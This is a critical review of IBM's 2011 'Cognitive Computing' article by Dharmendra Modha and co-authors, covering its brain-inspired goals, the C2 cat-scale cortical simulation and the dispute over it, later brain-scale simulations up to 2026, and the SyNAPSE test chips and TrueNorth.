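# "Cognitive Computing" (2011) by Dharmendra Modha and co-authors: its claims and what was built

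## What the article says cognitive computing is

"Cognitive Computing" is a 2011 article by Dharmendra Modha and five co-authors at IBM on how to learn from the brain to build a machine with the general abilities of a mind. It appeared in the August issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. In a short post on his website, Modha (2011) listed the other authors as Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, Steven Esser, Anthony Ndirango, Anthony Sherbondy and Raghavendra Singh. He wrote that they aimed to unite neuroscience, supercomputing and nanotechnology to find "the brain's core algorithms", meaning the basic procedures by which a brain turns what it senses into perception, thought and action.

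The US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for the work through a programme called SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics). Neuromorphic electronics have circuits modelled on the brain's. The US Department of Energy contributed time on a supercomputer.

Modha's *About Me* dates the founding of the project at IBM Research to July 2004. But a list of milestones he published in 2008, in *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program*, puts IBM's first funding of the project in March 2006 and the forming of his group in August of that year. The dates are consistent if 2004 marks the start of Modha's own efforts and 2006 the first money. In 2007 the group ran simulations with about as many neurons as half a mouse's cortex, and then a rat's, though Modha warned his readers, "It is not a rat brain!" The following year DARPA awarded $4.9 million for a nine-month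 first phase of its SyNAPSE programme, according to IBM's announcement, *IBM Seeks to Build the Computer of the Future* (2008). By the time the article came out, the group had added a cat-scale simulation and a wiring map of the macaque brain, and had reached the programme's second phase with its first chips (Modha, 2011, *Evolution of Cognitive Computing*).

### Neurons, spikes and ordinary computers

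A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and sometimes sends one of its own. Signals arrive on branching structures called dendrites, where they slightly raise or lower the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse of nearly fixed shape. The spike travels along a fibre called the axon, which in some neurons is more than a metre long.

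The spike travels to the end of the axon, where it reaches a synapse, the point of contact with another neuron. It triggers the release of chemicals that open channels in the receiving neuron and shift its voltage. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. The size of the shift depends on the strength of the synapse, which can change. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and most think it underlies learning and memory. The psychologist Donald Hebb conjectured that neurons that often fire together strengthen the connection between them. A later refinement, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, takes the order of firing into account. The connection from neuron A to neuron B grows stronger if A tends to fire just before B, and weaker if A tends to fire just after. Modha and his co-authors admit that nobody can say which mechanisms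 of plasticity matter most.

In mice and rats, synapses outnumber neurons by roughly 10,000 to one. Modha observed that the memory, communication, power and space needed to represent a brain all seem to grow with the number of synapses. He thought "synaptic network" was a more correct name for the brain than "neural network".

Nearly all computers use the von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches data and instructions from a separate memory. Everything the machine works on has to pass between the two, a constraint that John Backus, a computer scientist at IBM, named the von Neumann bottleneck. A brain does not separate memory from processing, because the synapses that store what an animal has learned are also where one neuron acts on the next.

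### One mechanism for the whole mind

"Cognitive Computing" opens by acknowledging that neither scientists nor philosophers agree on what the mind is. Modha and his co-authors use a working description of the mind as a set of processes of sensation, perception, action, emotion and cognition. They then define their project by its goal, "a coherent, unified, universal mechanism inspired by the mind's capabilities". They contrast this with "a collection of piecemeal solutions", in which engineers build each ability separately. By this definition, a machine with separate programs for vision, speech and planning would not count, however well it worked.

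In 2008, Modha distinguished cognitive computing from the field of artificial intelligence. He wrote that AI researchers start with a problem and look for an algorithm to solve it, whereas cognitive computing would first find the algorithm in the brain and then look for problems it could solve. He defined the project at the time as reverse engineering the brain's computational function to make "mind-like intelligent business machines". By 2011 the definition no longer included reverse engineering, though it was still the method. Building business machines was still a goal, but the article's main text does not discuss their safety or control.

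*Cognitive Computing* cites Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who wanted "a single set of mechanisms for all of cognitive behavior". Newell's work supports the goal of a unified account, but not the idea that the way to reach it is through the brain. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) gives Soar as his example of a unified theory. Soar is a software system with no simulated neurons, which he applied to human performance in tasks from typing to logic puzzles. He also held that cognitive science was not yet ready for a single theory and needed several attempts. His idea of unity was also looser, since in a passage that Gunzelmann quotes in *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a look back after 25 years, he allows that the mind may have "parts, modules, components, or whatever", so long as they mesh to produce behaviour.

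The article also gives its own evidence for that idea. The cortex, a sheet of tissue a few millimetres thick that covers the brain of every mammal, has a similar layered structure across its surface. Apes have far larger brains than rodents but do not devote a proportionately larger share of their genes to them, which suggests that the growing brain reuses a compact set of genetic instructions many times. And when experimenters rerouted the visual pathways of developing ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part came to process vision. These findings give Modha and his co-authors hope that the cortex repeats one small circuit, the canonical microcircuit, with local variations, and that this circuit runs the same algorithms whatever the sense involved. They want to reverse engineer it. They call its existence a prominent hypothesis, and say that its exact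 form is unknown and its role in computation has not been demonstrated. The ferret result fits the hypothesis well, but it would also fit a cortex with several learning procedures, each flexible enough to handle a new kind of input.

### The same words for Watson

IBM soon used "cognitive computing" also for Watson, its question-answering system, which had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, six months before the article appeared. Kelly and Hamm (2013) published a book called *Smart Machines: IBM's Watson and the Era of Cognitive Computing*. John Kelly was the IBM executive in charge of the strategy, and he wrote in the preface of a coming shift in technology: "At IBM, we call this the era of cognitive computing." The book's notes cite the 2011 article and several interviews with Modha, so the label then covered both his project and Watson.

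In January 2014 IBM announced a Watson Group, backed by more than $1 billion, to sell what the announcement called "cloud-delivered cognitive innovations" (reproduced by CIMdata as *IBM Forms New Watson Group to Meet Growing Demand for Cognitive Innovations*, 2014). One slide in IBM's February 2014 presentation *A New Era of Computing* is headed "Watson is cognitive computing", and another shows a timeline on which a "Cognitive Systems Era" begins in 2011. IBM's notice for a company event, *Catch John Kelly's Speech at the Cognitive Colloquium in San Francisco* (2015), implies the same starting year, since it credits Kelly with guiding the cognitive computing strategy for four years.

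By 2015, the meaning of "cognitive computing" had changed along with the product. *Cognitive Computing* (Banavar, 2015), a physics conference abstract from IBM's research division, described cognitive systems as ones that "learn from data, reason from models, and interact naturally with us". This definition lists what a system does without requiring a single mechanism or mentioning the brain, so a well-assembled collection of piecemeal solutions would satisfy it. Fortune (2015) explained "cognitive computing" as "another term for artificial intelligence", the field from which Modha had distinguished it seven years earlier.

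IBM's marketing of cognitive computing had some common ground with the article. The 2008 announcement of the DARPA award had already promised bankers and water managers a machine to make sense of their data, and the 2011 article lists the analysis of vast amounts of data from many sources among the expected benefits. But when IBM told business readers in an undated report that "Cognitive computing is here", it could not have meant cognitive computing as Modha's group defined it, because the group itself described the central part as undiscovered. What became of Watson is therefore not evidence for or against the article.

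### From brain data to a theory

The argument for studying the brain comes from the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, whom the authors quote at length. A system could carry out any given mental operation in very many ways, and someone who theorises without biological evidence has to search all of them. Facts about the brain rule most of them out and hint at which strategies evolution found. Modha and his co-authors restate this as engineers, treating the brain as one example solution to their problem and the observations of neuroscience as a partial set of constraints on its form.

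Connecting each of ten billion neurons directly to every other would take about 10<sup>20</sup> connections. An adult human brain has more than ten billion neurons but only about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, at least a million times too few. This constraint narrows the search for the brain's design by ruling out any that relies on every unit connecting directly to every other.

A brain-based design may still be a good one. Churchland and Sejnowski were writing about how to understand cognition in animals, so solutions that animals do not have were no use to them. An engineer can use any solution that works. If there are as many possible solutions as Churchland and Sejnowski say, probably many of them work without being based on neurons, and the brain is the best place to look only if those others are harder to find. Modha made a similar claim in 2008, when he called reverse engineering "perhaps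 the cheapest and quickest way" to a mind-like machine. The article does not support this claim with a comparison of costs.

The next step after data is simulation. The behaviour of a brain arises from interactions between its parts, which are neither random nor simple enough to solve with pen and paper. Such systems are often hard to understand by studying each part separately, but one can build a model and run it. Modha and his co-authors regard a large simulation as a scientific instrument and compare theirs to a linear accelerator. They say they do not expect thought to "spontaneously emerge" once the model is large enough. Researchers can use the simulator to state and test theories of neural computation, but the theories have to come from elsewhere or from clues in the simulator's behaviour. This is a modest claim, and more careful than much of what others have written about brain simulation.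 It also means that making the simulation bigger is not by itself progress towards the goal.

### The choice of spikes

"Cognitive Computing" discusses how much detail a simulation of the brain should leave out. A model that is too abstract consists of black boxes that may correspond to nothing in the brain, while one that is too detailed wastes computing power and obscures the principle with irrelevant facts. Modha and his co-authors concede that researchers cannot know the right balance in advance. They choose a middle path between the abstract networks of machine learning and simulations that follow the chemistry and branching of each cell. Their simulations use point neurons, which are model neurons without branches that a few equations describe. These neurons exchange spikes through synapses of changing strength.

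"Cognitive Computing" explains its focus on spikes with a thought experiment. If a simulation predicted the exact timing of every spike in a whole brain, for any stimulus in any context, it would reproduce whatever computing the brain does, because neurons communicate by spikes and the signals from the eye and to the muscles are also spikes. The article calls this uncontroversial, and it is hard to dispute.

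Modha and his co-authors then report two objections to going any further. Some researchers think spikes are too much detail, because the principles of cognition lie at a higher level and a spike-by-spike simulation hides them. Others accept that the right spikes would be sufficient but deny that anyone can get them without also simulating the branches of the dendrites, the concentrations of ions and the changing shapes of proteins.

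The thought experiment does not answer either group. It judges a finished simulation by whether it produces the right spikes, but doesn't specify what the model must include to produce them. A simulation that followed every molecule would also pass, if anyone could run it, so the test gives no reason to prefer point neurons. Learning adds to the difficulty because next week's spikes depend on how synapses change this week. Modha and his co-authors acknowledge that those changes may involve chemicals such as dopamine in ways that nobody has yet worked out.

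Passing the test also would not amount to finding an algorithm. Someone with a perfect copy of a brain would still need to work out what it was computing. The copy would be a useful instrument for this because it would be far easier to probe than the original, but the first group of critics could still say that the eventual explanation will not be about individual spikes.

Modha and his co-authors reply that few brain researchers dispute that neurons are the basic units of computation and spikes the messages between them. But critics on both sides can accept this and still doubt that neurons and spikes are the right level at which to study cognition, just as one can accept that a novel consists of letters without studying its plot letter by letter.

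"Cognitive Computing" also concedes a point that favours more abstract models. It reports that most neuroscientists have held that a neuron conveys information by its firing rate, the number of spikes in a given time, and that studies find most of the information in the rate, with some more in precise timing. If so, a model could perhaps replace each train of spikes with a single varying number, as most artificial neural networks do. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, defends the spiking approach better than its own advocates did. He argues that researchers check whether rates or timings vary with a stimulus, as an outside observer might, when they should ask which of the two causes anything in the brain. He finds the rate-based view ad hoc on that question, because each spike acts on the next neuron at a particular moment. His argument is a reason to keep spikes in a model of the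 brain's causal workings, but it does not establish that a machine needs them to think, or how simple the model's neurons can be.

Even if the right spikes would suffice, it does not follow that spikes are the level to study. Studying them is more reasonable as a bet, because spiking point neurons need little enough computation to be simulated in enormous numbers, and they preserve timing in case it turns out to matter. Modha had described it as a bet in 2008: "I believe that spiking computation is a key to achieving this vision."

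### Good news, bad news and ugly news

The article closes with a three-part forecast. The good news is that simulations of the cortex at human scale "appear inevitable within a decade", or by about 2021. Scale here refers only to the number of neurons and synapses, not to behaviour. The group's largest simulation, at cat scale, had reached about 4.5 percent of the human figure, so the forecast required roughly a 22-fold increase in ten years, based on the trend in supercomputers.

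A human-scale simulation might need many orders of magnitude more power and space than a brain does. "Cognitive Computing" attributes this to the von Neumann architecture. Conventional computers are fast, serial, centralised and clocked, and they separate memory from processing, whereas the brain is slow, parallel and distributed, with no central clock and no such separation. In its call for proposals, which Modha quoted in 2008, DARPA had put the efficiency gap on complex real-world tasks at a factor of one million to one billion. The proposed remedy was a neuromorphic chip, with a target of one million neurons and ten billion synapses per square centimetre.

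The "ugly news" is that the brain's core algorithms "are as yet undiscovered". Modha and his co-authors give no date or sequence of steps for discovering them. They ask for a sustained effort by researchers from many disciplines, with substantial resources, and hope that work on abstract networks, detailed biology and spikes will prove complementary. Yet these algorithms are the purpose of the whole project. Faster supercomputers could make the good news come true on schedule, and a better chip could deal with the bad news, without anyone learning what the simulated neurons should compute.

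## Brain wiring data and the cat-scale simulation

To simulate a brain, researchers have to decide which neurons to connect. Nobody had a complete wiring diagram of any mammal's cortex in 2011, so Modha's group relied on partial data. It used statistics on how often nearby neurons of each type and layer contact one another, mostly from a detailed study of the cat's cortex. It also made its own maps of the long fibres that join distant regions through the white matter beneath the cortex in macaques and humans.

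### The wiring maps

Modha and Raghavendra Singh published the macaque map in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They built it from other researchers' tracing experiments, in which a researcher injects a dye into one spot of a living animal's brain. Neurons take up the dye and carry it along their axons, so slices of the brain later show which regions connect to that spot. Each study covers only a few spots, so Modha and Singh merged 410 studies from a public database. The researchers who ran those studies had often divided the brain differently and used different names for its regions.

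Their network has 383 regions in the cortex and two deeper structures, the thalamus and the basal ganglia. It has 6,602 connections, each with a direction, since a region can send fibres to another without receiving any back. This is about 4.5 percent of the 146,306 (383 × 382) possible directed connections.

That looks sparse, and the 2011 article calls sparse wiring part of its central message about the brain's structure. But Nikola Markov, Henry Kennedy and colleagues found much denser wiring in macaque cortex, in a tracing study published in *Cerebral Cortex* in 2014. They divided the cortex into 91 areas, injected tracer into 29 of them, and used one procedure to count the labelled neurons in all the others. Among the 29 injected areas, they found 66 percent of the possible connections. More than a third of the connections in their data had not been reported before.

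The two percentages are not directly comparable. Markov's figure covers only the cortex, while Modha and Singh's regions include many in the thalamus, whose parts have few connections with one another. Modha and Singh also divided the brain more finely. Splitting every region in two quadruples the number of possible connections but usually increases the number of real ones by less, so a finer map of the same brain looks sparser. Markov's group also counted very weak connections, and the connections it counted varied in strength by a factor of about 100,000.

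The most important difference is probably how the two studies treat missing evidence. In a map merged from the literature, a connection nobody has looked for appears the same as one that does not exist, so the 4.5 percent is best read as a lower limit.

Markov's result makes it harder to believe that a simple blueprint could describe the long-range wiring, as Modha and his co-authors hoped. If most cortical areas connect to most others, much of the information must lie in how strong each connection is, and Modha and Singh's map records only whether a connection exists. The result is still consistent with the claim that individual neurons connect sparsely, because each neuron reaches only a tiny fraction of the others.

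Researchers cannot inject tracers into living people, so the human map used magnetic resonance imaging. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, explains the method, which his group called BlueMatter. The scanner measures how water diffuses through the brain, and water moves more easily along a bundle of fibres than across it. BlueMatter generated 180 billion candidate pathways, then searched for the subset that best fitted the measurements as a whole. Modha called the result the highest-resolution map of its kind. He acknowledged that the scans are coarse compared with the tissue, so many different sets of pathways could fit them. This kind of scan also cannot show which way signals travel along a fibre.

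Neither map influenced the group's 2009 cat-scale simulation, which modeled a large expanse of cortex with realistic local wiring and an attached thalamus. At that point, the group was still working on dividing the simulated cortex into areas, such as visual and motor cortex, and adding long-range connections between them. The 2011 article describes the work on those connections as still under way.

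### One step of the simulation

The group's simulator, C2, ran on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers, which have many thousands of processors, each with its own memory. Every processor handled a share of the neurons and the synapses leading into them. C2's main technique was to update neurons at regular time steps and synapses only when something happened to them (Modha 2007, *Supercomputing 2007*).

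At each tick, typically one millisecond, a processor recalculates the voltage of each of its neurons from the input that neuron has received. If a neuron fires, the processor sends a message to every processor that holds one of that neuron's targets. The message takes effect after a delay of 1 to 20 milliseconds, which represents the time the spike takes to travel along the axon. The receiving processor then looks up the relevant synapses and passes input to their target neurons in proportion to each synapse's strength. It also adjusts those strengths by spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

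Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives avoids most of the computation. Modha and his co-authors assume that a neuron fires about once a second, so a typical synapse is idle in 999 of every 1,000 time steps. A cat's cortex has about 6 trillion synapses. Updating all of them at every step would take 6,000 trillion operations per simulated second, while updating only those that receive a spike takes 6 trillion. Updating the cat's nearly one billion neurons at every step adds another trillion.

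Memory use can't be reduced this way, because C2 has to store the strength of every synapse, even idle ones. It needs about 16 bytes per synapse, or 96 terabytes for 6 trillion synapses. Dawn, the Blue Gene machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that the group used in 2009, had 144 terabytes of memory. That is enough for about 9 trillion synapses, almost exactly the size of the group's largest runs.

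The group's conference paper, "The Cat Is Out of the Bag", reports two of these simulations. The first had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, with wiring based on the cat measurements. The second had 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, with connections drawn at random from simpler probabilities. The neuron counts differ because the models have different numbers of synapses per neuron, about 5,500 in the first and 10,000 in the second.

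Modha says both runs were 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, and elsewhere gives a factor of 83 for the largest model. One second of brain activity therefore took between 83 seconds and about 17 minutes to simulate. That is fast enough for watching a response to a stimulus but too slow for most research on learning. At a hundredth of real time, simulating a single day of experience would occupy one of the world's largest computers for more than three months.

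The simulated cortex resembled real cortex in some ways. When the group stimulated it, activity passed from the thalamus to layers four and six of the cortex and then to layers two, three and five, with delays that matched those in mammals. Activity also oscillated at 8 to 12 cycles per second and at more than 30, as it often does in real brains. The path of the activity is weak evidence for the model because the wiring the group put in largely determines it. The rhythms are better evidence because the group didn't program them in directly, but many networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons oscillate, including ones that do nothing useful.

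The simulations produced no cognitive function. One demonstration used the IBM logo as the stimulus, and Modha warned viewers that the simulator was not learning it. He also wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat". He claimed that C2 let his group record from billions of components at once, while experimenters could record from a few hundred brain regions at best.

### The dispute over "cat-scale"

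A few days after the announcement, the neuroscientist Henry Markram sent an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, with copies to reporters, in which he called IBM's report a scam and "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation". Markram had done pioneering work on how the timing of spikes changes synapses. He led Blue Brain, a simulation project in Lausanne that had begun in 2005 as a partnership with IBM. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, quotes the letter.

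Markram's scientific objection was that C2's neurons were too simple for a billion of them to amount to anything like a cat's brain. C2 modelled each neuron as a point, with one electrical compartment. Blue Brain used hundreds of connected compartments per neuron, based on laboratory measurements of many types of cell, so signals could interact along the branches before they reached the cell body.

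Modha replied that he had never said they did. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected every journalist who called the simulation a cat brain, telling them it was "cat-SCALE". He was right on this narrow point, because his group had defined scale as a number of neurons and synapses and had reached that number. In 2011, "Cognitive Computing" kept to the same position, saying that nobody should expect cognition to emerge from the simulations. But "cat-scale" invited misunderstanding and was probably the wrong term, since he had to keep correcting journalists about it.

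Markram's letter also did not show that a useful simulation needs his level of detail. In Scientific American's excerpt, Seung agrees that real neurons have complexities that simple models miss. But he also reports plenty of evidence that a model even simpler than Modha's, in which a neuron just adds up weighted votes, approximates many neurons well, though it fails badly for some. Blue Brain had its own weakness. It lacked a wiring diagram and assumed that neurons connect at random wherever their branches touch, a rule to which researchers had already found exceptions.

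Seung's main criticism was that Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion of success, and he thought the same doubt applied to both projects. "Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim it's like a brain", he wrote. A finished simulation could be judged by whether it is indistinguishable from the real animal, but that test can't show whether a project that is nowhere near finished is going in the right direction. Seung pointed to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Its wiring diagram was already known, but nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system, partly because good models of its neurons were lacking. Muir (2026) still put the re-creation of a small animal's brain function several years away in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a May 2026 article for the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle.

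Calling C2 a scientific instrument does not fully answer this criticism, because an instrument is valuable for what researchers discover with it. The 2009 results mostly matched what neuroscientists had already seen, and the article names no theory of the brain that C2 had confirmed or ruled out.

The work was a clearer success as computing. It won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a rival team in the same DARPA programme, told IEEE Spectrum he was impressed that C2 had spread the work over 147,000 processors with a deviation of only 0.3 percent. According to Berkeley Lab, a director at Livermore said the runs had helped to test Dawn because they used all its nodes and memory.

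### Human scale within a decade

The article forecast human-scale simulation by about 2021. In 2009, Modha had made a more exact forecast of 2019, on a machine with 4 petabytes of memory and a speed of 1 exaflop/s, a billion billion calculations per second. The memory and speed figures follow from the cat-scale run. The largest model ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine of 0.5 petaflop/s, so running it in real time would need about 42 petaflop/s, and a model 22 times larger would need about 920 petaflop/s, or nearly 1 exaflop/s. The group counted 2 trillion synapses as one percent of human scale, and the full 200 trillion would take 3.2 petabytes of memory at 16 bytes each.

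IBM quickly reached numbers of this order. In *1014*, Modha (2012) reports a run of a new simulator, Compass, with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. The run used Sequoia, a Livermore supercomputer with 1.5 petabytes of memory, and was 1,542 times slower than real time, so one simulated second took about 26 minutes. It finally used the macaque map, as the model for the long-range wiring between 77 regions.

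But Compass simulated a chip design, IBM's TrueNorth, whose neurons and synapses the engineers had simplified to save power and space. The simulated neurons averaged about 260 synapses each, compared with thousands in C2. Modha said, "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain." Compass hardly counts as the human-scale cortical simulation that the article had forecast a year earlier.

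Researchers have since returned to models of the brain. A group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany plans to simulate a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that the team had demonstrated that such a network could run on JUPITER. But the largest network run in the underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* by Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, less than a third of the synapses in IBM's 2009 runs. It ran on 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, an Italian machine.

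For bigger networks, Golosio and colleagues had four processors each build its share of a network as if thousands of others were building the rest. This gives good estimates of memory use and construction time, but it doesn't simulate spikes traveling through the network. The figure for JUPITER is an extrapolation from such tests. No report of the full run appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

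Another group reached this goal first. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. They distributed the neurons across the brain in proportion to the local volume of grey matter in MRI scans, and took the long-range wiring from diffusion scans like those used for BlueMatter. The neurons are points, as in C2, but the synapses never change, so the program can recompute a synapse from a random seed whenever a spike reaches it instead of storing it. The computation took about 48 minutes, but Feng and colleagues do not state how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so its speed cannot be compared with real time.

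| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Share of IBM's 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2, 2009 (larger synapse count) | 900 million | 9 trillion | 4.5% |
| Compass, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 69% |
| Jülich group's largest reported run, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 1.3% |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 50% |

Whether CerebroSim counts as human scale depends on which estimate of human synapses is used. It has only half the synapses that IBM's group assumed for the cortex alone. But estimates for the whole brain range from 60 to 240 trillion, and the 2011 article gives about 100 trillion. By that figure, the forecast came true in 2026, about five years late, though CerebroSim lacks the learning synapses that C2 had in 2009.

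Slow progress in hardware explains part of the delay. No machine passed 1 exaflop/s on the standard TOP500 test until 2022, three years after the date forecast in 2009. Feng and colleagues write that they left plasticity out because the biological evidence is too thin to set its parameters across a whole brain. Hardware no longer explains the omission. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and its 13 petabytes of memory could hold 200 trillion synapses of C2's kind about four times over.

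Seung's question about success also remains open for the new simulations. Feng and colleagues compare the firing of 5,638 neurons in a healthy and an epileptic version of their model, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and brain scans. A much smaller model, which the Jülich researchers published in 2024, has matched brain data better. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* says it represents one hemisphere of the human cortex with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses. It predicts experimental data ranging from the spiking of single neurons to how activity in different areas rises and falls together. Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER project, argues that size still matters, and told New Scientist that large networks can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones, as Tangermann reports. Thomas Nowotny of the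 University of Sussex replied in the same article that simulations the size of a brain are still not simulations of the brain.

None of these models would satisfy Markram, and a simulation of the mouse cortex shows how much computing power it would take to do so. In 2025 a Japanese and American team used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, to simulate 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* suggests using the model to study how seizures spread, for example. In 2006 IBM had simulated 8 million point neurons and 50 billion synapses on 4,096 processors. For about the same number of neurons, the Fugaku simulation needed 145,728 nodes, each with dozens of processor cores. Feng and colleagues put the simulation's estimated speed at 7.31 petaflop/s. A human cortex of 20 billion neurons has more than 2,000 times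 as many, so simulating it at the same level of detail and the same pace would take roughly 16 exaflop/s, about six times LineShine's theoretical peak.

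## The chip the article promised and the chip IBM built

"Cognitive Computing" proposed a chip that would avoid the von Neumann bottleneck by storing each synapse's strength where the chip uses it. The target of one million neurons and 10 billion synapses per square centimetre works out at 10,000 synapses per neuron, as in mice and rats, so the chip had to be richly connected as well as small.

### Synapses made from nanoscale devices

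The target of ten billion synapses per square centimetre leaves each synapse a square 100 nanometres wide, even with no space for anything else. *Spike-based Neuromorphic Computing for Next-Generation Computer Vision* (2023) puts the number of transistors needed for a synapse in ordinary silicon at roughly ten, so the target would require 100 billion transistors per square centimetre. TrueNorth, the chip IBM finished in 2014, has about 1.3 billion per square centimetre. Ordinary silicon of that period could not have met the target even with one transistor per synapse.

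The 2008 plan was instead to make each synapse from a single nanoscale device, which is what "nanotechnology" meant in the project. *IBM Seeks to Build the Computer of the Future* listed a demonstration of such devices among the company's aims for the first nine months.

One candidate was phase-change memory, which uses a material that conducts electricity well when its atoms form a crystal and poorly when they are disordered. Electrical pulses shift the material between these states in small steps, and it keeps its state without power, so its conductance can represent the strength of a synapse. Engineers lay one set of wires across another and put a phase-change device at each crossing, a layout called a crossbar. A spike puts a voltage on an input wire, and the current through each device is that voltage multiplied by the device's conductance. The currents add up on the wires that lead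 to the neurons. Each device therefore stores a synapse's strength and multiplies by it in the space of one wire crossing.

IBM's partners at Stanford could adjust such a device in steps of one percent, giving it at least 100 values, according to New Electronics' *Nanoscale device holds promise for brain inspired computing*. They also hoped to stack the devices in layers. In *Nanoscale electronic synapses using phase change devices*, Jackson, Rajendran and colleagues (2013) found pulses that changed the devices much as spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes synapses. They thought crossbars of the devices could approach 100 billion synapses per square centimetre, ten times the target in *Cognitive Computing*, but they tested learning only in simulated networks.

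Large arrays turned out to be much harder to make than single devices. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (Rajendran, Sebastian and colleagues, 2019) describes the obstacles that remained a decade after the plan. Rajendran had been on IBM's original team. Phase-change devices needed too much current to program, and their conductance was not stable enough over time. Some rival devices varied too much from one to the next. Voltage also drops along the wires of a large crossbar, and the circuits around its edge take up space.

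IBM did not use these devices in its chips. In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, Modha (2014) attributes the brain's advantage over computers to its materials and its architecture, and writes that his group focused on architecture. He had already played down the choice of memory in 2011, when he told Popular Science, "A bit is a bit is a bit" (*New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember*). He meant that any memory device computes nothing until someone designs an architecture around it. This is true, but the kind of memory largely determines how many synapses fit in a square centimetre.

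### The two test chips of 2011

IBM announced its first two test chips on 18 August 2011, the same month the article appeared. Both used SRAM, the fast memory in ordinary processors, instead of nanoscale synapses. SRAM needs several transistors for each bit. Each chip was a single core with 256 neurons, and IBM made both with a 45-nanometre process.

One chip had 262,144 programmable synapses, in a grid of 1,024 input lines by 256 neurons. It could not learn, so the group trained a network to recognise handwritten digits on another computer and copied the result onto the chip. The other had 65,536 synapses, in a 256-by-256 grid, and adjusted them itself by spike-timing-dependent plasticity. According to the abstracts of the two technical papers, which Modha (2011) reproduced, learning is difficult to fit on a chip because giving every synapse its own learning circuit takes up an enormous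 area. IBM's engineers rearranged the memory so that synapses could share learning circuits, and the number of circuits then grew only with the number of neurons.

In an announcement quoted in Gianchandani's *Mind-Powered Chip* (2011), IBM said the team had demonstrated simple applications in navigation, machine vision, pattern recognition, associative memory and classification. IBM also promised that computers built from such chips would learn from experience and would not need traditional programming, but only the smaller grid had shown any learning.

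### One time step of TrueNorth

IBM developed TrueNorth, which it presented in August 2014, from the design that could not learn. The chip has 4,096 cores, each with 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a 256-by-256 grid of synapses. Each synapse is one bit, either on or off, whereas the C2 simulator used 16 bytes, or 128 bits, per synapse.

The chip works in steps of one millisecond. Diehl, Pedroni and colleagues (2016), in *TrueHappiness*, give the rule for a step, which in a single line is:

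V<sub>j</sub>(t) = V<sub>j</sub>(t − 1) + Σ<sub>i</sub> A<sub>i</sub>(t) × w<sub>ij</sub> × s<sub>j</sub>(G<sub>i</sub>) + λ<sub>j</sub>

- V<sub>j</sub>(t) is the stored value of neuron j at step t. It corresponds to the voltage across a real neuron's membrane.
- V<sub>j</sub>(t − 1) is the value left over from the previous step.
- Σ<sub>i</sub> means adding up the terms for all 256 input lines of the core.
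- A<sub>i</sub>(t) is 1 if a spike arrives on line i during this step, and 0 if not.
- w<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the synapse between line i and neuron j is on, and 0 if it is off.
- G<sub>i</sub> is the type of line i, one of four.
- s<sub>j</sub>(G<sub>i</sub>) is the weight that neuron j gives to lines of that type, a whole number from −256 to 255.
- λ<sub>j</sub> is the leak, a fixed amount that the chip adds at every step. A negative leak makes the stored value drain away.

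If V<sub>j</sub>(t) reaches the neuron's threshold, α<sub>j</sub>, the neuron fires. In the setting that Diehl and colleagues used, the chip then subtracts α<sub>j</sub> from the stored value.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 100, a stored value of 95 and a leak of −1, and spikes arrive on three lines. Its synapses with two of the lines are on, and its weights for those lines' types are +10 and −3. The third synapse is off, so that spike has no effect. The new value is 95 + 10 − 3 − 1 = 101, so the neuron fires and keeps a value of 1 for the next step.

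The spike then travels to one input line of one core, which can be anywhere on the chip, and arrives 1 to 15 steps later. That core's grid passes it to as many as 256 neurons at once. *Spiking Optical Flow for Event-based Sensors Using IBM's TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System* (2017) reports that this reduces communication 256-fold compared with sending a separate message to each target. Rajendran and colleagues explain that each core has one neuron circuit, which computes its 256 neurons in turn. The circuit is fast enough to finish all of them within a one-millisecond step.

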